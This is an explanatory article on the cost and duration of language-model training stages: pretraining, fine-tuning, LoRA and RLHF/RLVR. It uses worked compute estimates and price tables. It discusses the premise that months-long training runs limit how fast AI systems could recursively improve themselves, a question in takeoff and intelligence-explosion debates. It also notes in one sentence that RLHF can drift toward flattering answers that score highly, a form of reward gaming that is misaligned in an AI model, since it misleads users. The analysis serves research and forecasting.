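# The cost and speed of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

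## How are models trained, and why does training time matter to arguments about AI risk?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could come next in a passage. Developers start with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes them until the predictions are good, so nobody writes the prediction rules by hand. The first and usually longest stage of training is pretraining, which uses an enormous body of general text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the result into a model that answers questions, writes code or solves mathematics problems. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

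The cost and length of each training stage matter to anyone who pays for training. They also matter to a long-running dispute about AI risk, over how quickly each generation of AI systems could produce a better one if AI systems took over AI research. Many people on both sides have assumed that long training runs determine that speed.

### Weights, tokens and the gradient step

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two of the network's nodes. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program that feeds text through the network. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

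Text enters the network as tokens. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert describes tokens as chunks of words. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one.

Training changes the weights in small steps. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the model has reached the word "is". In the forward pass, the tokens go through the network layer by layer, and a probability for every possible next token comes out at the end. Say "Paris" gets 20%. The error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. (Had "Paris" got 90%, the loss would have been about 0.1.) The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. That figure is the weight's gradient.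 The update moves each weight a little way against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. After all the other weights are adjusted slightly in the same way, "Paris" becomes slightly more likely in that position.

The backward pass makes this practical. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that one forward and one backward pass give the gradients of all the weights together, and that the two passes take comparable amounts of computation. Estimating the gradients by changing one weight at a time would take a separate forward pass for each of several billion weights.

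In real runs, the computers usually process many small batches, add up the gradients, and update the weights once per large batch rather than after every sentence (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). The next step starts from the new weights, so the steps have to happen one after another. In a run that is tiny by current standards, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens. Each batch held 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the run took roughly 24,000 steps in a row.

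### The stages in order

Every stage uses this same gradient step. The stages differ in the text that goes in and in where the error signal comes from.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in text from the web, books, code and documents. Lambert says it usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and Bengio and colleagues say it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage gives the model its knowledge of the world, its command of language and its broad abilities. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if filling in a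 list. A post-trained model given the same words produced Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Many developers next continue pretraining on selected data, a stage often called mid-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Both papers place the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, with fewer tokens than pretraining and more than fine-tuning. The data is weighted towards code, mathematics and instruction-style text, with ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Mid-training strengthens chosen abilities while keeping general ones intact. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents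 among the abilities strengthened.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. Error is calculated as in pretraining, but only on the response tokens. This stage teaches the model to treat a prompt as a request and to reply in the expected format. The datasets are small. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe led to ChatGPT, used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million.

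For many requests nobody can write down the one right response, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. Developers gather them from people, or nowadays often from another AI model, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response would win. The model in training then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps raise the probability of responses that score well. In outline, the training maximises

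average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since this stage began, and β sets how heavily that counts. The brake is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it, training can drift towards long-winded or flattering answers that score highly and serve the user badly. RLHF changes the quality and manner of whole responses, where supervised fine-tuning works on one token at a time. It did not take much data at first: InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

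The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the model's final answer to a problem matches the known one, or whether the code it wrote passes its tests. RLVR makes the model better at problems whose answers can be checked, and Lambert adds that the gain can carry over to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Tülu 3's training included only a short run of RLVR, on about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made RLVR central to the training of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and continued it until scores on a range of benchmarks levelled off.

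Generating training material during the run considerably slows both kinds of reinforcement learning. Pretraining and fine-tuning use text that exists before the run begins, whereas reinforcement learning uses rollouts, which are the model's own complete attempts at a task. Researchers call the training on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the model rather than an older one. Each step then has to wait for the model to generate new rollouts.

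The order of the stages is partly habit. DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and the second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a newer pattern in which developers train many specialist models and merge their skills into one. Developers' emphasis has also shifted. Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) lists the focus as RLHF in 2022, a cheap form of fine-tuning in 2023, mid-training in 2024 and RLVR in 2025, with pretraining as the required foundation throughout.

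*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. At 4 billion of the 50 billion pretraining tokens, this raised the model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. That figure comes from the best of four random starts, and some starts produced no gain at all. The instability went away after about 10 billion tokens. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reinforcement learning alone helped but never matched fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can therefore begin well before pretraining ends, at least for a small model and easy arithmetic, provided the model already gets a few answers right.

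### Compute, money and calendar time

When someone calls a kind of training "cheap", they may mean that it takes little compute, little money or little calendar time. Training that takes little of one doesn't always take little of the others, so it helps to treat them separately.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on real numbers, and a standard approximation gives the total for a training run:

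FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP and the backward pass about 4N. Generating a token without training on it requires only the forward pass. For the billion-weight model above, the formula gives 6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹⁰, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this formula instead of measured running time because its result, unlike the work a computer actually does, doesn't depend on the details of the software.

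The cost of training is the number of GPU-hours times the hourly price, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) calculates how much compute money buys on Nvidia's A100, an older chip that rents for about $1.50 an hour. Its peak speed is 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that, so an hour's rent buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 40% figure is the weak point in the calculation, since a chip waiting for data costs as much as a busy one. The same paper assumes a lower percentage while a model is writing rollouts, which makes each FLOP of that work more expensive.

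Calendar time is how long everyone waits. If the work divides perfectly, it equals GPU-hours divided by the number of chips.

Suppose that, at those A100 prices, a student trains the billion-weight model on one rented chip while a company trains a much larger model on 10,000 chips.

| | Chips | Calendar time | GPU-hours | Money | Compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 1 | 28 days | 672 | about $1,000 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
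| Company | 10,000 | 12 hours | 120,000 | $180,000 | 5.4 × 10²² |

The student's run is cheap and slow. The company's run costs about 180 times as much and finishes 56 times sooner.

Past some point, adding chips raises the cost of a training run and saves hardly any time. In theory, 672 chips could finish the student's run in an hour for the same $1,000. But the run consists of about 24,000 sequential steps, so each step would have to finish in 0.15 seconds, and all the chips would have to combine their gradients before the next step could start. A batch also holds only 512 sequences, which is fewer than one per chip.

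### The months-long-training premise

The idea that a machine might improve itself very fast is much older than language models. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces it to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, later developed a more concrete version called seed AI. The LessWrong forum's entry *Seed AI* defines this as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code, without human help. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that such a loop would probably either fizzle out or accelerate very sharply, rather than proceed at a gentle pace. In this picture, the AI can use an improvement almost immediately, because it only has to edit its program and run the new version.

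Neural networks fit that picture badly. A language model's source code is short, and most of its abilities are in its weights, which no programmer can read and edit line by line. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised roughly this objection, arguing that the working code would probably be small and already well optimised, while the mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections.

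If training is what changes the weights, and training a leading model takes a long time, then each round of self-improvement has to wait for a run to finish. This is an objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed. The research organisation Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading system at about three months, but does not accept that retraining would stop the acceleration. The objection took shape when training consisted almost entirely of one long run. According to the research group Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU's AI Act was being drafted. By November 2026, Lambert was citing estimates that post-training takes most of a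 frontier lab's compute.

The months-long-training premise is that an AI consisting of neural weights can become more capable only through training runs that last months. It combines two claims, that greater capability requires new weights and that weights good enough to matter take months to produce.

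## What does a pretraining run cost, and how long does it take?

The premise that training takes months comes from pretraining. How long a run takes depends first on how much arithmetic it needs. A good estimate is FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens.

### Where the factor of six comes from

In the forward pass, the network multiplies each weight by one of its layer's inputs and adds the product to a running total. This multiplication and addition make 2 FLOP per weight for every token.

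The backward pass uses each weight's position twice. It computes the weight's gradient, and it also computes how the loss would change if the layer's inputs moved, because the layer before it needs that figure to find its own gradients. Each calculation takes another multiplication and another addition, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per weight per token, and the two passes together cost 6. (The update itself happens only once per batch of millions of tokens, so it hardly counts.)

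The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. For Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized Meta model, Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much compute as the rest of the network at about 50,000 tokens of context. Pretraining usually uses much shorter passages, so the omission is small.

N needs a bigger correction for the many recent models that use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model uses only some of its weights for any given token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later used as the starting point for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion weights. Most of them are in blocks that each contain one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, from which the network picks eight for each token. As a result, only 37 billion weights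 are active for each token. If all 671 billion were active, the same run would take 18 times as much compute.

### Two runs from 2024

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported using about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. At that rate, the whole run takes 2.66 million GPU-hours, which is 1,300 hours, or about 54 days, on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $5.3 million.

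Epoch AI concludes that the reported cost, which many people thought was too low to be true, is if anything high for a model of this design. It compared the reported GPU-hours with the computation the run needed. If an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, then 2.66 million hours could have supplied about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run needed only 23% of that. DeepSeek therefore appears to have used its chips rather inefficiently. If it had hidden most of its GPU-hours, its efficiency would have looked implausibly high. The $5.3 million covers chip time in the pretraining run and leaves out salaries and experiments.

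Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a useful comparison because it uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. Meta reported that training took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Active weights | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
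| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 30.8 million |
| Chips | 2,048 | up to 16,384 |
| Calendar time | about 54 days | at least 78 days |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.3 million | $62 million |

Nearly all of the difference in cost comes from the number of active weights. The two companies performed almost the same amount of computation per GPU-hour, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process faster than the 16-bit numbers Meta used, but its lower utilisation offset that advantage.

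Meta's and DeepSeek's runs differed much less in calendar time than in cost. Meta's was almost 12 times as large but took perhaps one and a half times as long, because Meta had eight times as many chips.

Compute is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but does significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods that produce better models with the same compute.

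### How large are the runs of 2026?

The 2024 figures are unusually good because both companies published details of their training. Leading developers mostly keep their compute secret, so outsiders rely on estimates and trends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in March 2023, and that Google used 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. It also found that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. If compute kept growing fourfold a year from Gemini Ultra, the largest runs would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

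On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That upper limit is only about two and a half times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

News reports disagree about who said this. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) credit Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, and the second places the statement on the social network X. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) the same day. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the clearest account, in which McCandlish gives the number on X and Kaplan's article explains how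 so little compute could be enough.

McCandlish certainly stated the figure. Kaplan's article probably contains it too, because *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, attributes the figure to the article and quotes the accompanying remark that many of the models "used considerably less".

The figure also appears to cover post-training, including reinforcement learning, as well as pretraining. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified this on X. This is second-hand, but backslashN links to the post, and neither of the two people who replied disputed it. If it is right, pretraining alone took even less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of these models.

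The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may include Anthropic's largest models, and the growth trend tracks the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, guesses that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest model lines, went over 10²⁶, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ but now thinks that was too high. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and hardware, but they show that the statement could be true even if a few runs were much larger.

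At the 2024 rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 81 million GPU-hours and cost about $160 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This conversion is rough because newer chips do more computation per hour and rent for different prices.

According to 自由時報, McCandlish says so many people guessed too high because much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, which let a model do more with the same compute or less. Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

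None of this necessarily applies to other companies. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, a model of similar strength from OpenAI or Google may well have taken more compute.

### Why can't a developer just add chips?

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days on 2,048 chips. Using 110,000 chips couldn't have cut that to one day, because the gradient steps have to happen one after another, as in the student's billion-weight run.

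If each of DeepSeek's batches held 60 million tokens, the run would take about 250,000 steps of 19 seconds each. For the run to finish in a day, each step, including the forward and backward passes and the combining of gradients, would have to take about a third of a second.

The obvious way round this is to use bigger batches and take fewer steps. This works up to a point. A batch is a sample of the training text, so the gradient it yields is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the text as a whole. A larger batch averages away more of the noise, which makes each step more reliable. Once the estimate is already good, though, there is little noise left to remove. A standard approximation is

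steps needed ≈ S × (1 + b / B)

where B is the batch size, S is the number of steps that training would need with noiseless gradients, and b is the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. Compute is proportional to steps times batch size, so it grows as S × (B + b).

A developer whose batch size equals b needs 2S steps to finish the run. With ten times as many chips and a batch ten times as large, each step takes about as long as before, but the run needs only 1.1S steps. This cuts the calendar time by 45% and multiplies the cost by 5.5. Another tenfold increase would save only about 8% of the remaining time, because the run needs at least S steps at any batch size.

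The value of b tends to rise as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and their gradients are harder to distinguish from noise. Large runs can therefore use larger batches than small ones. This helps explain why extra chips have been more useful for training bigger models in a few months than for training the same model in a few days.

Communication between chips is the other obstacle, and Epoch AI estimated how long it would take for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek spread the model's experts across many chips, so a token's data usually had to travel between chips to reach the eight experts that processed it. The data for one token is a list of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each. Sending that list to eight experts, in each of 58 blocks, for 14.8 trillion tokens, adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes. If each of the 2,048 chips receives 50 gigabytes per second over the network, these transfers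 take about 11 days.

That covers only the outward transfer in the forward pass. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass needs similar transfers. Epoch AI estimates that, without optimisation, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips did other calculations, and by routing tokens to experts that were close together, where connections are faster. Utilisation was still only 23%.

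Adding chips usually makes the problem worse. If the batch stays the same size, each chip has less arithmetic to do per step, but the chips still have to combine gradients for all the weights. Communication therefore takes up a growing share of each step, and less of it can happen while the chips are doing arithmetic.

### Have training runs been getting longer?

Developers have let training runs get longer, even though their growing supply of chips could have kept them short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of frontier training runs grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2020 to around 2025. If that trend continued, runs would last a year by about March 2029.

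The finding is based on 42 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, only 19 of which had estimates of both compute and duration. Epoch AI fitted one line to the models' actual training compute, which grew 4.8 times a year, and another to the compute that the same hardware could have supplied in exactly one year, which grew 3.2 times a year. The lines meet when an actual run lasts a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in run length of 1.5 times a year, so the headline figure of 1.4 is approximate. The date when the lines meet is even less certain. Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for it, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030, and the wider one seems safer because the estimate is based on so few runs.

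Epoch AI doubts that training runs will last much longer than a year, mainly because a run that starts later can overtake one already under way. The later run can use better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget.

Suppose a developer has a fixed deadline, must choose its chips and methods when the run starts, and can do 7.4 times as much useful training per month for each year it waits. Starting 12 months before the deadline yields 12 units of training, one per month. Starting six months before yields about 16, because the developer trains 2.7 times as fast for half as long. Starting three months before yields about 13. The best run length in years is 1 / ln(G), where G is the yearly growth factor. That is six months when G is 7.4 and a year when G is 2.7.

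Faster progress therefore favours shorter runs. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario put the longest sensible run at six months. Competition between products also favours shorter runs, since a model earns nothing while it is still in training. If progress or investment slowed, longer runs would make sense again. Allowing runs of up to three years moves the crossing point in the 2029 forecast to 2031.

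A developer can also add chips or change methods partway through a run, in which case the model's assumption no longer holds and the argument for waiting is somewhat weaker.

Working backwards from March 2029 at 1.4 times a year gives a run of about 76 days for mid-2024, close to the minimum of 78 days for Llama 3.1 405B, and between five and six months for December 2026. Anthropic's figure isn't enough to confirm that the trend holds in 2026, because it gives the compute but not the number of chips. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is a cluster equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. At Meta's 2024 efficiency, that cluster would take about four and a half months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is near the trend, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about five weeks. Many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP and would take less time on either cluster.

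In the 2026 data, better base models arrive at short intervals. Kaplan's article includes a chart of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. As 机器之心 reads the chart, three unreleased Anthropic models scored 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. If each came from a separate five-month run, Anthropic must have had several runs going at once. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are probably continuing to pretrain existing models instead of starting from scratch. Each later model would then build on the original run, so producing an improved one could take much less time than a full run.

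Deliberate delays have also begun to affect the schedule. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment research and on protecting its weights from theft.

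## How cheap is fine-tuning, and what does low-rank adaptation save?

Fine-tuning a model takes as much compute per token as pretraining it. Both run a forward and a backward pass through the same weights, so the rule of 6 FLOP per active weight per token still holds. Fine-tuning takes less compute overall because it uses far fewer tokens.

For a model with 70 billion weights, all of them active for every token, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, about as many examples as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, those 10 million tokens take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Pretraining takes 1.5 million times as much compute because it uses 1.5 million times as many tokens.

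Few developers publish how much computing each stage of training took, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family of models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the pretraining of the 32-billion-weight model at about 1.05 million GPU-hours. The post-training specific to its Instruct version, which answers without reasoning at length first, took 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.7% as much. That figure covers fine-tuning, training on preferences and a short run of reinforcement learning, but not an earlier round of fine-tuning that the Instruct version shares with a reasoning version, so the true share is somewhat higher.

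These figures cover only the final runs, and most of the spending on post-training comes earlier. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report running each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. This is one reason why post-training the reasoning version took about 9 of the project's 56 days. According to Morrison and colleagues, experiments and failed runs accounted for more than 91% of the compute in every post-training stage, compared with 68.5% in pretraining. At that ratio, a $1,000 final run comes with at least $10,000 of experiments and failed runs.

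Producing the examples also takes compute. The institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate and filter data for post-training. All the final runs for Olmo 3 together took 1.49 million GPU-hours, though they ran on different chips, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Why does full fine-tuning need so much memory?

A company that can run a 70-billion-weight model often can't fine-tune it, because training has to keep much more in the chips' memory. Running the model takes 2 bytes per weight, or 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training takes about 16 bytes per weight. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory during training, breaks this down as follows:

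| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
| --- | --- |
| The weight, as a 16-bit number | 2 |
| Its gradient, as a 16-bit number | 2 |
| A more precise, 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| A running average of the gradient | 4 |
| A running measure of how much the gradient varies | 4 |

The last three items belong to the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight. The usual optimiser, Adam, uses the two running figures to choose a suitable size for each change. The 32-bit copy is needed because most changes are tiny. Near 0.5, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart, so a change of 0.00001 would be lost to rounding. In the 32-bit copy, many such changes can add up.

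At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.12 terabytes of memory. That fills fourteen H100s, leaving no room for the intermediate results used in the backward pass. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same 16-byte count as *ZeRO* (2019).

### How low-rank adaptation works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. The developer freezes each weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices called B and A, and adds their product to W:

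W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the rank, r, is 16. Then A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. A condenses the layer's 8,192 inputs into 16 numbers, and B turns those into adjustments to all 8,192 outputs. Together, B and A form the adapter, which can therefore respond to only 16 features of the input, though training determines which 16. The constant α scales the adapter's effect. It is commonly set to 32, which at rank 16 multiplies BA by two. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before the adapter was added.

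W has 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. The two thin matrices together have 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Only the trained numbers need gradients and optimiser state. If the adapters add up to 0.4% of 70 billion, they take about 4.5 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, on top of 140 gigabytes for the frozen weights. The total falls from 1,120 gigabytes to about 145. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported a reduction from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The 350 gigabytes is exactly 2 bytes per weight. (The 1.2 terabytes is well below 16 bytes per weight, so the full fine-tuning run must have stored its training state more compactly than *ZeRO* assumes.)

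Developers can also compress the frozen weights, since training never changes them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites researchers who fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory, which is well under one byte per weight.

Adapters are also easy to store and swap. With rank 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, the saved file for GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A server can hold one copy of the base model and use a different adapter for each customer.

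LoRA saves much less compute than memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows why by counting the operations for one token and one matrix with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add operations, N² for each of the three calculations behind the factor of six. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights in W. It still needs the rest of the backward pass, because the error signal has to travel back through the frozen weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The adapter itself adds 6Nr operations, so the total is 2N² + 6Nr. With N at 8,192 and r at 16, that is 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, and the rule of thumb becomes 4 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6.

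The time saved can be even smaller. A third less arithmetic should make training 50% faster, but *LoRA* measured a 25% speed-up on GPT-3. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which compares ways of keeping small models up to date with the news, found no measurable speed-up.

### What does a fine-tuning job cost?

Suppose the company runs its 10-million-token job with LoRA on eight H100s. At 4 FLOP per weight per token, the job takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the eight chips perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they finish in 875 seconds, or roughly 15 minutes.

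| 70-billion-weight model | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 10 million | 10 million |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Memory for weights and training state | 1,120 GB | 1,120 GB | about 145 GB |
| GPU-hours | 4.4 million | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $8.8 million | $6 | $4 |
| Time at the speed of eight H100s | 62 years | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |

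The eight chips together have 640 gigabytes of memory, so only the LoRA job would fit. LoRA saves the company about $2 of computation and means it doesn't have to find a bigger cluster. Even with ten trial runs first, the chips would finish in under three hours.

Small customers usually pay more than $2 an hour. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, charges $8.00 an hour for an H100, so the job would cost about $16 there. Many customers pay by the token instead of renting chips. The table gives current prices from Fireworks, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* (for its LoRA training service), and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

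| Service | Model | Weights (active) | Price per million training tokens | 10 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | $0.44 | $4 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | $4.10 | $41 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | $5.61 | $56 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $32.00 | $320 |
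| Fireworks AI | Qwen 3.6 35B | 35 billion (3 billion) | $2.14 | $21 |
| Fireworks AI | Kimi K3 | not listed | $32.55 | $326 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini | undisclosed | $5.00 | $50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | $25.00 | $250 |

Inkling has 36 times as many weights as Qwen3.8-27B but costs only 37% more to train, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Longer texts raise the price. Thinking Machines Lab charges $4.84 per million tokens to train Kimi-K2.6 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and $15.40 on texts of up to 128,000. Attention, which the 6 × N × D rule leaves out, probably explains much of the difference.

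The prices are well above the cost of the computation. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on a million tokens should take about 0.075 GPU-hours by the 4-FLOP rule, or 60 cents at the Fireworks rate for an H100. Both companies charge $4.10. The difference presumably covers idle chips, lower utilisation on small jobs, and profit.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and plans to block new jobs from existing customers starting on 6 January 2027. Its fine-tuning price list includes only the two GPT-4.1 models, which are several generations old. Outsiders who want cheap fine-tuning therefore mostly have to use models whose weights are public.

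### Does low-rank adaptation work as well as full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model, on instruction examples from Tülu 3 and worked reasoning from OpenThoughts3. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and kept the best of a range of learning rates for each rank. They compared the methods by loss, which gives cleaner results than benchmark scores.

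At high ranks, LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. A neural network can store about 2 bits per weight, and typical training text contains about 1 bit per token that the model couldn't already predict. From this, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* derives a very rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many trained weights as the responses have tokens. At rank 32, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has almost 90 million weights, which is plenty for a 10-million-token job. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would exceed that by a factor of about 170,000, so a small adapter can't be expected to replace it.

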